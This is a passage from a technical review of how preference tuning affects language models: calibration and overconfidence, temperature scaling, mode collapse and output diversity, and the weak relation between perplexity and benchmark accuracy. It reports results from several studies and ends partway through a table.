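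Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison with six newer pairs of models on the exam questions of MMLU. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting predictions by confidence. They also measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome, for which lower is better. In the table, both versions of each model received the same plain prompt, without a chat template:

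| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | Expected calibration error, base → tuned | Brier score, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 68.8% | 6.6% → 11.8% | 0.171 → 0.189 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 78.6% | 5.7% → 8.0% | 0.123 → 0.141 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 4.3% → 24.0% | 0.171 → 0.239 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 82.1% | 4.0% → 11.3% | 0.114 → 0.128 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 57.0% | 6.2% → 38.4% | 0.197 → 0.381 |
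| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.4% | 10.3% → 22.3% | 0.142 → 0.226 |

Every tuned model answered more questions correctly than its base model but had a worse Brier score. Gemma 3 4B gained more than seven points of accuracy while its Brier score nearly doubled. Anyone who judged these models only by the quality of their probabilities would conclude that tuning had made them worse at the exam. The study did not report log loss, which punishes confident errors more severely than the Brier score does.

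The chat template explains only a small part of the overconfidence. Tuning raised the expected calibration error by an average of 13.1 points, and adding the template raised it by another 2.7. The answer's place in the conversation also affects confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models an answer either as their own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, then asked how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher for the models' own replies, depending on how the question was asked. Presenting a model's answer as the user's therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining. It also follows that the right temperature for one format can be wrong for another.

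Within a single format, one temperature can remove most of a tuned model's calibration error. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, fitted temperatures to tuned models on multiple-choice questions. Fitting to known answers reduced the expected calibration error from 10.8% to 1.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 16.7% to 2.3% for Qwen2.5 14B. Their own method, which uses the base model as a guide instead of known answers, reduced it to 2.9% and 2.4%.

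The team also compared the predictions read off each layer of the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. When both versions chose the same answer, their predictions hardly differed across the layers, and tuning had mainly inflated the final confidence. When they chose different answers, their predictions diverged sharply at an intermediate layer. Raising the temperature can make the tuned model less confident in its new answer but cannot restore the base model's answer.

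Other repairs retrain the model. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) retrains one RLHF-tuned and three DPO-tuned models with an objective based on the entropy of their predictions. It also tests whether calibration learned on one kind of question carries over to another, which fitting a temperature on a single benchmark does not guarantee.

### Whether overconfidence explains the whole rise

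The multiple-choice results don't show that overconfidence explains the entire rise in perplexity. The tuned models answered at least as many questions correctly as before tuning, and a single temperature removed most of their calibration error, but choosing among four options is very different from predicting the next token of a novel. Low calibration error also doesn't show that a model can tell which answers are correct. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four options, a model that always gives each option 25% is perfectly calibrated but does no better than chance.

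Overconfidence also can't explain why tuning worsened the ranking of next words in the Shannon Game, or why it lowered accuracy on Psych-201, a drop that Binz and colleagues found.

The models' uncertainty offers another test. Let $L$ be a model's loss on a text and $H$ the average entropy of its predictions on that text, which is the loss it would have if its own probabilities were correct. By the formulas of Mattei and Loureiro, the slope of the loss with respect to $1/T$ at a temperature of 1 is $L-H$. The curvature $V$ is the average variance of the log-probabilities. If the curvature stays roughly constant, the best temperature lowers the loss by about

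$$\frac{(L-H)^2}{2V}$$

In Yuan and colleagues' experiment with the base model Qwen3-8B, lowering the temperature to 0.7 raised the loss by 0.21 nats per token, which implies a $V$ of roughly 2.3 if the model was initially calibrated. If tuning then raises the loss by 0.4 nats, about as much as in Seed-OSS, and leaves the entropy on human text unchanged, $L-H$ is 0.4. The best temperature recovers only about 0.03 nats, less than a tenth of the rise.

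The assumption of unchanged entropy comes from *Predicting vs. Acting*, which found that the predictions of Llama 2's tuned versions had about the same entropy on human text as those of the base models. If tuning had only sharpened every prediction, the entropy would have been clearly lower. The calculation combines figures from three model families, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that tuned models often give high probability to the wrong continuations of human text, rather than too much to the right ones.

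The remaining nine tenths still may not be lost information, because rewards and the squeezing effect change probabilities unevenly, and a single temperature can't reverse uneven changes even if the model has kept everything it learned.

### Refitting the temperature on held-out documents

A direct measurement would be better than this estimate, and it would cost little:

1. Divide a collection of held-out documents into a fitting set and a test set.
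2. For both the base and the tuned model, find the temperature with the lowest loss on the fitting set.
3. Report both models' losses on the test set before and after the correction, along with the fitted temperatures.
4. Repeat the procedure with a separate temperature for each kind of text, such as news, fiction and code.

The part of the gap that temperature scaling closes is due to miscalibration. If the base model is well calibrated, the part that remains is an upper limit on how much refinement error has risen. If using a separate temperature for each kind of text closes much more of the gap than using a single one, tuning has distorted the model's confidence differently in different kinds of text.

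More flexible corrections would remove more of the calibration error, but their results would be harder to interpret. Berta and colleagues warn that a very flexible correction can overfit. A language model's prediction also assigns probabilities to many thousands of tokens, and a list that detailed could almost identify the passage that led to it. An unrestricted correction could then add information about the right continuation that the model's prediction lacked, which a single temperature can't do.

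No published study appears to refit a preference-tuned model's temperature on ordinary documents and report the remaining gap. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) come closest in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. They measured log loss on Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems for base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They then lowered the base models' temperature in steps from 1 to 0.8 and compared the results with those of the instruction-tuned versions.

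Lower temperatures and instruction tuning both raised the loss on human text and reduced the entropy of the models' own text. But a lower temperature affected models of all sizes about equally, while instruction tuning changed the larger Qwen2.5 models more than the smaller ones. This difference by size did not hold in every model family, so it is weak evidence that tuning does more than sharpen the output distribution.

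In the largest tuned models, the entropy of the models' own text fell below their loss on human text, which Cao and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. But tuned models write unusually predictable text, and their predictions can be much less certain on text by others, so this comparison can't replace refitting the temperature. Cao and colleagues did not do that refit, which would mean raising the tuned models' temperature until their loss on the human text stops falling.

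## Mode collapse and what perplexity sees of it

Mode collapse occurs when a tuned model's answers concentrate on a few similar ones. For example, if a hundred users ask an assistant for a story about the sea, ninety may get one about a lonely lighthouse keeper. This fault differs from overconfidence about facts. The same assistant may be well calibrated on trivia and still give most users similar stories, because calibration on questions with a correct answer doesn't depend on how varied its stories are.

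A model's output can lack variety at three levels. The model may repeat its own phrases within one answer, or tell nearly the same story each time it answers the same prompt. It may also repeat itself across prompts, ending both a story about a dragon and a story about a divorce with a lesson on friendship. A model may do well at one level and badly at another, since fifty copies of the same story can each have a rich vocabulary.

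### Two perplexities that move in opposite directions

Suppose people open sea stories in four equally common ways, and each opening is a single token. The table compares four invented models by their perplexity on human openings and on their own.

| Model | Probabilities of the four openings | Perplexity on human openings | Perplexity on its own openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people | 25% each | 4.0 | 4.0 |
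| Partly collapsed | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Collapsed | 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 31.9 | 1.2 |
| Often writes nonsense | 16.3% each, 34.8% for a nonsensical fifth | 6.1 | 4.7 |

The collapsed model assigns a probability of 1% each to three quarters of the human openings. Each of these adds 4.6 nats to its loss, compared with 1.4 for the model that matches people, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. These openings barely affect perplexity on the model's own text, because the model rarely writes them. Perplexity on its own text is the exponential of the entropy of its predictions, so it falls towards 1 as variety disappears.

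The partly collapsed model and the one that often writes nonsense have the same perplexity on human openings, although the first has too little variety and the second too much. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the data they should match, depending on the dataset.

If the collapsed model can continue all four kinds of story as well as before, its only extra loss is about 2.1 nats on the single token that opens the story. Averaged over a 500-token story, this raises perplexity by just 0.4%, although the model has almost stopped writing three of the four kinds. The rise in Seed-OSS of about 0.4 nats per token would add up to 200 nats over the same length, nearly a hundred times the loss at the opening. A narrower range of plots can't explain a rise of that size, so tuning must also have changed how the model predicts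 wording throughout the text.

### Variety at each stage of training

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made an early systematic comparison of SFT and RLHF. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They measured variety in wording by counting distinct word sequences, and variety in meaning with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. On both measures, the RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied than the SFT model's. The difference was smaller for summaries of different posts. A third measure, based on how often summaries contradicted each other, showed no meaningful difference.

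The team also used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model. On the first two measures, these picks varied across posts about as much as ordinary SFT summaries, or more, so the reward model's preferences alone don't explain the loss of variety across posts. In instruction following, where answers are longer, the measures showed no meaningful difference between SFT and RLHF, but this may be because the measures don't work well on long texts.

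Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured variety token by token. Their branching factor is the perplexity of a model on its own text, as in the last column of the table, averaged over whole answers:

$$B(x)=\exp\left(\frac{H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)}{N}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's answers to prompt $x$ and $N$ is their length in tokens. A branching factor of 3 means the model has, on average, the equivalent of three equally likely next tokens. The team sampled 50 answers per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Base models had branching factors two to five times those of their tuned versions, and up to ten times at the start of an answer (for example, 12 against 1.2).

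The branching factor usually fell as an answer went on, in both base and tuned models, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. When the researchers replaced the beginning of an answer with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. Some narrowing within an answer therefore comes from a model conditioning on its own text, and tuning adds to this narrowing.

How much each training stage lowers the branching factor varies between models. In story writing, SFT lowered it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5% for OLMo 2 7B. For the 13B version, the figures were 14.9% and 25.6%. In a separate series of models, SFT reduced it from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or RLHF then brought it to about 2.17.

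Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the newer Olmo 3 7B through three kinds of training. The Think version learned in SFT from reasoning written by two other models. The Instruct version started from Think's SFT checkpoint but used data from a wider range of sources. The remaining models skipped SFT and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average distance between their embeddings. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety:

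| Training | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7% | 93% |

In both full pipelines, SFT removed more variety than preference tuning did. DPO removed little from Think, but Think had little left to lose.

In creative writing, Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also distinguishes variety in a model's token predictions from variety in its finished answers, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. A model's branching factor can stay high even when its answers share one idea, because the model can phrase that idea in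 many ways.

### When different models give the same answer

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked whether using several models would restore variety. They had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times and compared the answers' embeddings, for which a similarity of 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same self-help motto word for word.

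The convergence is real, but smaller than it appears when these figures are compared with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests.

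When asked for a metaphor about time, the original models compared it to a river in 90% of their answers. This could be mode collapse or an accurate reproduction of a very old human habit. Only human answers to the same request could show which, and when Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, they suspected that AI had written most of them. Both studies also tested finished assistants, so they don't show how much of the similarity came from tuning.

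### Causes in the data and in the objective

Human raters may push models towards conventional answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and found that the answer a base model considered likelier tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness. They therefore write the reward as the answer's true quality plus a bonus for being typical:

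$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Inserting this reward into the formula for ideal RLHF gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, the exponent sharpens the distribution as a low temperature does. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, an answer that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These estimates use the average log-probability per token, so they can't be used directly in a formula for whole answers. Equally correct answers may also differ in quality, and raters may prefer likelier answers partly because they are clearer.

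Even unbiased rewards can lead to collapse. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) analyze the ideal solution, which multiplies the reference model's odds of one answer over another by $e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and $\beta$ is 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer $e^{100}$ times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, as when every correct solution earns one point, the odds don't change, so a rare correct solution stays just as rare relative to a common one, however weak the KL penalty. They propose adding a bonus to the reward of good but rare answers, which makes all good answers equally likely in the ideal solution. In tests on language models and models of chemical structures, this improved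 both quality and variety.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward. A model can reach the highest possible average by always giving one best answer, so this goal provides no incentive to give any others. The KL penalty only counteracts that pressure.

Two experiments fit this account poorly. When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, summaries of the same post became less varied, not more. The Olmo models that went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety without any KL penalty. One reason may be that real training stops well short of the ideal solution.

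The SFT data also matter. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that Think collapsed so sharply because it was trained to imitate only two models. Instruct's broader data typically restored 40% of the variety lost at SFT. The chat template may also contribute. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the template's markers make answers to open-ended requests less varied, even at high temperatures.

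### Prompts that bring variety back

Zhang and colleagues recover variety with verbalized sampling, which prompts the model for several answers and the probability of each. For example, instead of asking for one joke about coffee, a user asks for five and the probability of each. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. Direct requests to name a US state mostly produced California and Texas. But with verbalized sampling, Claude 4 Sonnet generated probabilities for all fifty states that were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

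The stated probabilities may not be essential. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with asking for all the answers. With a limit of 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers when asked for all of them and 87.2% with verbalized sampling. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. Writing a list also creates variety by itself, because the earlier answers are in the model's context and it can avoid repeating them. Varied lists are therefore weaker evidence that a model has kept its original distribution than the accurate frequencies of the states are.

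Rewording a request for a single answer helps less. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as asking the model to play a poet known for startling imagery. The answers' embeddings became much more varied, and the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

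When Karouzos and colleagues switched off Think's step-by-step reasoning, its answers stayed just as uniform. They conclude that changes at inference time cannot fix collapse on their own. They did not try asking for several answers at once, as verbalized sampling does, so their result doesn't conflict with that method's gains.

### When less variety is damage

When a question has one right answer, variety in a model's answers is often error. Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B on science and mathematics questions from MMLU. With cautious sampling, the base model got 78.0% right and the tuned model 78.5%. When they raised the temperature to 1 and allowed every token, the base model dropped to 63.5% and the tuned model only to 75.9%. The tuned model's more concentrated output distribution made it more reliable without reducing its accuracy.

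Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only, to estimate how much of the lost variety had come from errors. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing wrong programs. On mathematics problems, 57–64% remained, and on instructions with strict format rules, 83%. The loss that remained is real narrowing among correct answers. They also cite *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), which found that preference-tuned models can be more varied than others if one counts only high-quality answers.

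A narrower range of good answers matters in fiction. In the creative-writing task, the effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for Think and Instruct. This may not matter to someone who wants one story, but a magazine that generates a hundred would notice the repetition. Collapse also harms anyone who uses a model to sample survey answers or write varied software test cases.

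Search also needs variety. A user can let a model attempt a hard problem many times and keep any solution that passes a check. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $s$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, known as pass@$k$, is $1-(1-s)^k$. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 30% of the time, while a tuned model always solves the first and never the second. With one attempt per problem, the tuned model solves 50% on average and the base model 30%. With 16 attempts, the base model's rate rises to 99.7%, while the tuned model's stays at 50%.

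Karouzos and colleagues measured both kinds of success on GSM8K. They also took a majority vote among the 16 answers, which helps only if the model doesn't make the same mistake every time:

| Olmo 3 model | Correct in one attempt | Correct at least once in 16 | Gain from majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 56% | 94–97% | 24 points |
| Reinforcement learning only | 50–61% | 94–97% | 22–26 points |
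| Think | 93% | 94–97% | 0.4 points |

Tuning made Think far more reliable, but the base model could already solve almost all the problems given enough attempts. Every model was close to the maximum at 16 attempts, so GSM8K could hardly have revealed a loss, though harder tests can. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and co-authors in which base models overtook models trained by reinforcement learning when both had many attempts. They also cite Dang and co-authors, who found that SFT on reasoning improved success in one attempt but reduced it over many.

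Of two tuned models, Think solved more HumanEval problems in one attempt (87.7% to 81.2%), but Instruct solved more within 16 attempts (98.2% to 95.7%). So mode collapse can reduce capability as measured by the best of many attempts, even if the same training improves the first attempt. Failing all 16 attempts doesn't prove that a model has lost the solution, because the solution may have become too rare to appear.

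### Measuring collapse directly

Perplexity on human text can rise because a model's output has collapsed, because it has become too varied, or because its style has changed while its range of ideas has not. Perplexity can also stay stable despite collapse, since averaging over tokens can hide the loss of whole kinds of story. The branching factor is a better guide because it measures the model's own uncertainty, and a low value indicates predictable text. But it doesn't distinguish a new idea from a new phrasing, or a creative answer from nonsense.

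A more informative test is to sample many answers to each prompt from the base and tuned models, discard the unacceptable ones, and count the distinct ideas among the rest. Human answers to the same prompts would show how much variety to expect. For problems with checkable solutions, pass@$k$ at several values of $k$ directly measures whether variety helps. Averaging different measures into one score can hide differences between models. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) reports similar combined variety scores for SFT and several kinds of preference tuning, although the embedding measure alone showed differences between them.

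## Perplexity against benchmark scores

Recent studies that measure likelihood and accuracy in the same tuned models find that the two are only loosely related. If higher perplexity indicated damage, the models whose perplexity rises most in tuning should also lose the most benchmark accuracy. Developers have known since 2022 that tuning can lower benchmark scores, but the early studies compared those losses with reward or human ratings rather than perplexity.

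### The alignment tax in early models

Ouyang and colleagues ran GPT-3 and its tuned versions on public benchmarks. The table gives the scores of the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included a few worked examples. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, and BLEU compares word sequences in a translation with those in a reference translation.

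| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, questions about a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, questions that need counting or arithmetic (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation (accuracy) | 79.1% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

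Plain RLHF lowered scores by almost 18 points on SQuAD and 13 on translation. The RLHF models started from a different SFT model than the one in the SFT column, so that column does not show a halfway stage. Their starting model had made fewer passes through the examples and had also trained on some pretraining text. Some scores improved. Accuracy on RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another, rose from 61% to 71%.

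The model in the last column also trained on random documents from GPT-3's pretraining data during RLHF, eight for every answer it wrote. This restored the SQuAD score, raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's and recovered about three quarters of the losses on DROP and translation. A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising the penalty to 100 times its usual strength sharply reduced the reward but still did not restore the SQuAD and DROP scores. One likely reason is that only the pretraining updates act directly on how the model predicts documents.

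The best evidence from InstructGPT that perplexity and capability move together is that training on documents, which lowers the loss on them, also repaired the benchmark scores. But those documents also contain stories, translations and factual passages, so the model was being trained on the tested skills while its perplexity improved. Because the experiment changed perplexity and capability at the same time, it can't show that one measures the other.

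How far the tuned models fell below GPT-3 also depended on the prompt. Without worked examples, the SFT model scored 15.8 on DROP, almost 12 points below GPT-3, but with examples it scored slightly above GPT-3. For the RLHF model, examples reduced the gap from about 14 points to 7.

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked benchmark scores while tuning OpenLLaMA, a 3-billion-parameter model. They had the model write several answers to each prompt and trained it on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension fell steadily, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. No single measure of damage could have reflected both the early gain and the early losses.

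Most of the remedies Lin and colleagues tried, such as stopping early or penalising changes to the parameters, preserved abilities but lowered reward. Averaging the parameters of the models before and after RLHF gave the best compromise. They then varied the proportions between layers and applied this method to Zephyr-7B-β, a model tuned with DPO. Its reading comprehension score rose from 37.5 to 38.9, and its win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%. At least part of the loss of ability was therefore avoidable. These results do not show that the tuned model had kept the missing abilities, because averaging mixes in parameters from a model that still had them.

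Both studies describe old models, and tuning does not always lower benchmark scores. In the calibration study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, all six newer models answered more MMLU questions correctly after tuning than before.

### A correlation near zero

*EvoLM* provides the broadest comparison of perplexity with accuracy after tuning. The researchers trained over 100 models from scratch, with up to 4 billion parameters each. They pretrained the models on educational web pages, usually continued pretraining on mathematical text, and then applied SFT on worked mathematics problems. They also trained many of the models with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The tests covered mathematics, code, logic, tables and common sense.

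Across the tuned models, the correlation between perplexity on validation text and accuracy was close to zero on each dataset. The team also had an 8-billion-parameter reward model score the solutions written by models that shared one 1-billion-parameter base. This score's correlation with accuracy was between 0.62 and 0.84 on most tasks but low for common-sense questions. The comparison favors the reward model because it scores the same solutions that determine accuracy, while perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that someone else wrote.

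The team attributes the lack of correlation to miscalibration. That is plausible, but a correlation across models can't distinguish miscalibration from other causes. A coefficient near zero also doesn't rule out a relation over a wider range of perplexity, because even a strong relation could be hard to see if the models differed little in perplexity.

The focus on mathematics also limits the result. The reinforcement learning rewarded correctness rather than human preferences, so it was not preference tuning. Shi and colleagues had found that models with higher likelihoods did better on factual questions, but these tests contained little plain factual recall. The models were also weak. A typical 1-billion-parameter model solved 13% of the mathematics problems in one attempt after SFT and 18% after reinforcement learning.

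Even in mathematics, accuracy can be measured in several ways. After more than four passes through the reinforcement learning data, the models still improved at solving problems in one attempt but solved fewer of them within 16 attempts. A change in perplexity could not have tracked both trends, because they moved in opposite directions.

### Likelihood and accuracy on three tasks

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, measured how a single DPO recipe changed both the accuracy of a model's answers and the probability it gave to the correct ones. The model was Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and the three tasks concerned company filings with the US securities regulator:

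- **Extraction:** read a passage and return the company's stock symbol, the section and the filing date.
- **Tool calls:** write a command in JSON, a structured data format, that names a search tool and its arguments.
- **Routing:** sort a query into one of five categories by writing a fixed label, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE.

After SFT on examples from the same field, the model trained on 549 preference pairs. In 378 of them, the preferred answer was a long analysis, and the rejected one was a shortened version without its numbers and dates. In the other 171, a correct tool call competed with one that named the wrong tool. Let $\ell(y)$ be the average log-probability per token of an answer. The loss was

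$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\sigma(m)-\lambda\,\ell_\theta(y_w),\qquad m=\beta\big(\big[\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big]-\big[\ell_\theta(y_l)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big]\big)$$

with $\beta$ and $\lambda$ both set to 0.5. The first term is DPO with averages in place of sums, so that length alone does not decide a comparison. The second is an SFT loss on the chosen answer, which counters likelihood displacement. It worked as intended: the chosen answers stayed about as likely as before, and at least 96% of the growth in the margin $m$ came from pushing down the rejected ones.

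Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds and used an equivalence test to decide whether an ability had survived. An ordinary significance test is designed to detect a change, and with few runs it can easily miss a real loss. An equivalence test counts an ability as preserved only if the data rule out a change of a chosen size, which Yuan set at 5 percentage points in either direction. The 90% confidence interval for the change had to lie within those limits both across seeds and across test questions. At least seven of the eight seeds also had to stay within 5 points individually.

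Yuan fixed this plan after two pilot runs and before the other six. Leaving out the two pilot seeds does not change any verdict. The dates come from the project's own records, since the code became public only in October 2026.

| Task | Accuracy before → after | Change in points (90% interval across questions) | Equivalence test | Change in log-probability of the correct answer, nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
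| Extraction | 97.50% → 96.95% | −0.55 (−1.80 to +0.86) | Preserved | −0.15 |
| Tool calls | 98.75% → 95.23% | −3.52 (−5.31 to −1.95) | Not shown to be preserved | −1.04 |
| Routing | 93.75% → 63.59% | −30.16 (−34.92 to −25.47) | Not preserved | −1.47 |

These are rises of about 16%, 180% and 330% in perplexity on the correct answers. The larger the rise, the more accuracy the model lost, as one would expect if likelihood measured damage. But three tasks can fall into the same order by chance, and the accuracy losses were not proportional to the changes in likelihood. The log-probability of correct answers fell 1.4 times as much in routing as in tool calls, while accuracy fell more than eight times as much.

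### What could explain the order

Yuan favors format as the explanation for the order of the losses. Most of the preference pairs rewarded long analytical prose, which is very different from a bare routing label. Direct practice does not explain the order, because tool calls lost accuracy despite appearing in the preference data, while extraction kept its accuracy without appearing there.

The model may also have done well on extraction because it was familiar with the material. At least 81 of the 160 extraction test questions combined a company and a section that also appeared together in the source of a preference pair. Three tasks are too few to separate the effect of familiarity from that of format.

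Yuan also scored well-formed extraction answers that gave the wrong section or the wrong company. The log-probability of these wrong answers fell by an average of 0.40 nats per token, compared with 0.15 for the correct answers, and the gap between right and wrong widened with all eight seeds. Judged only by the perplexity of the correct answers, the model would have appeared to get worse, even though it had become better at telling them from these alternatives.

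### Why accuracy and likelihood fell by different amounts

In the accuracy tests, the model always output its most probable token, so an answer changed only when a different token became the most probable. If a token starts with a probability close to 1 and its log-probability falls by 1.04 nats, it still has a probability of about 0.35. The answer stays the same if many alternatives share the remaining probability, but is wrong if one alternative takes most of it.

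Averaging over tokens also hides where an answer goes wrong. A tool call consists largely of brackets, quotation marks and fixed names. Of the 45 tool calls that went from correct to wrong across the eight seeds, 35 had the wrong stock symbol, the part the model has to fill in freely. A routing label has only three to six tokens, and one wrong token makes the whole label wrong. Because tool calls are much longer than labels, their total log-probability fell further, yet the model still got most of them right.

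The comparison between tasks doesn't test Yuan's suggestion that JSON's rigid structure protects an answer against shifts in probability, because extraction answers are also in JSON and their log-probability hardly fell.

The two measurements in the table also come from slightly different versions of the model. Yuan trained and tested it with its parameters rounded to four bits, a common way to save memory, but calculated the log-probabilities with the unrounded base model. Four-bit log-probabilities are available from step 20 of the 180 training steps onwards. Combining them with the accuracy of each seed over the same steps gives a closer match:

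| Task | Change in accuracy from step 20, points | Change in log-probability from step 20, nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | −1.8 | −0.008 |
| Tool calls | +3.4 | −0.22 |
| Routing | −21.6 | −1.59 |

Between step 20 and the end, the model became better at tool calls even though the correct calls became less likely. Part of this gain was a recovery from an accuracy drop of almost 7 points in the first 20 steps. Extraction lost some accuracy with almost no change in likelihood. Only routing still shows a large fall in both, so the neat order of the main results depends on the starting point and on numerical precision.

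Precision affected the preference margin even more. At the end of training, the same models' average margin was about 7 with four-bit parameters and about 3 with the unrounded base model. Likelihoods from different numerical formats are therefore not safe to compare, even for the same tuned model.

### A collapse that came from the scoring

Halfway through training, average extraction accuracy was 61.6% when the scoring program required an exact match with the reference answer. Most of the counted errors were harmless differences in how the model named a section, such as "Item 1" instead of "1". After Yuan changed the program to treat such forms as equal, accuracy at the same point was 98.8%.

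Yuan introduced this rule after seeing the apparent collapse in a pilot run, so it could have been a convenient way to remove a bad result. But the rule only ignores capitals and added titles in section names, and Yuan settled on it before the main experiment. The change of form was also mostly temporary, falling from 37% of answers at its peak to 9% at the end.

Format problems and real errors can occur together, as they did in routing. Midway through training, almost 20% of the answers were labels the model had invented, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. This share later fell to 11%, while the share of queries given a valid but wrong label kept rising and reached 26%. More lenient scoring would not make those valid but wrong labels correct, so the loss in routing is capability damage under this prompt and scoring method.

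The experiment addresses only a small part of the general dispute about perplexity. It trained 0.034% of the parameters of one small model, in 8 of its 32 layers, on artificial preferences that were easy to tell apart. Every run included the SFT term, and likelihood was measured on short, structured answers rather than books or newspaper articles. The results show that likelihood and accuracy can diverge after DPO, but not how often this happens in a commercial assistant.

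### Assigning losses to stages of training

A lower score in a finished assistant doesn't show which stage of training caused it. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, made it possible to tell by testing their models after each stage. They wanted Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an existing assistant, to answer questions about 265 long articles from memory. They first continued its pretraining on 449 million tokens of synthetic text about the articles, then used preference pairs to help it retrieve what it had learned.

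In each preference pair, the chosen answer was a reference answer and the rejected one came from the model itself. In about two thirds of the pairs, however, the rejected answer was factually correct, and ordinary DPO would have lowered its probability because of its style. Yamamoto and Kawahara reversed the preference in these pairs and weighted them so that the pressures towards the two styles cancelled out at the start of training.

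They used six general benchmarks to check for side effects:

| Benchmark | Original assistant | After continued pretraining | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 64.7% | 61.4% | 61.2% |
| HellaSwag | 75.7% | 76.4% | 75.7% |
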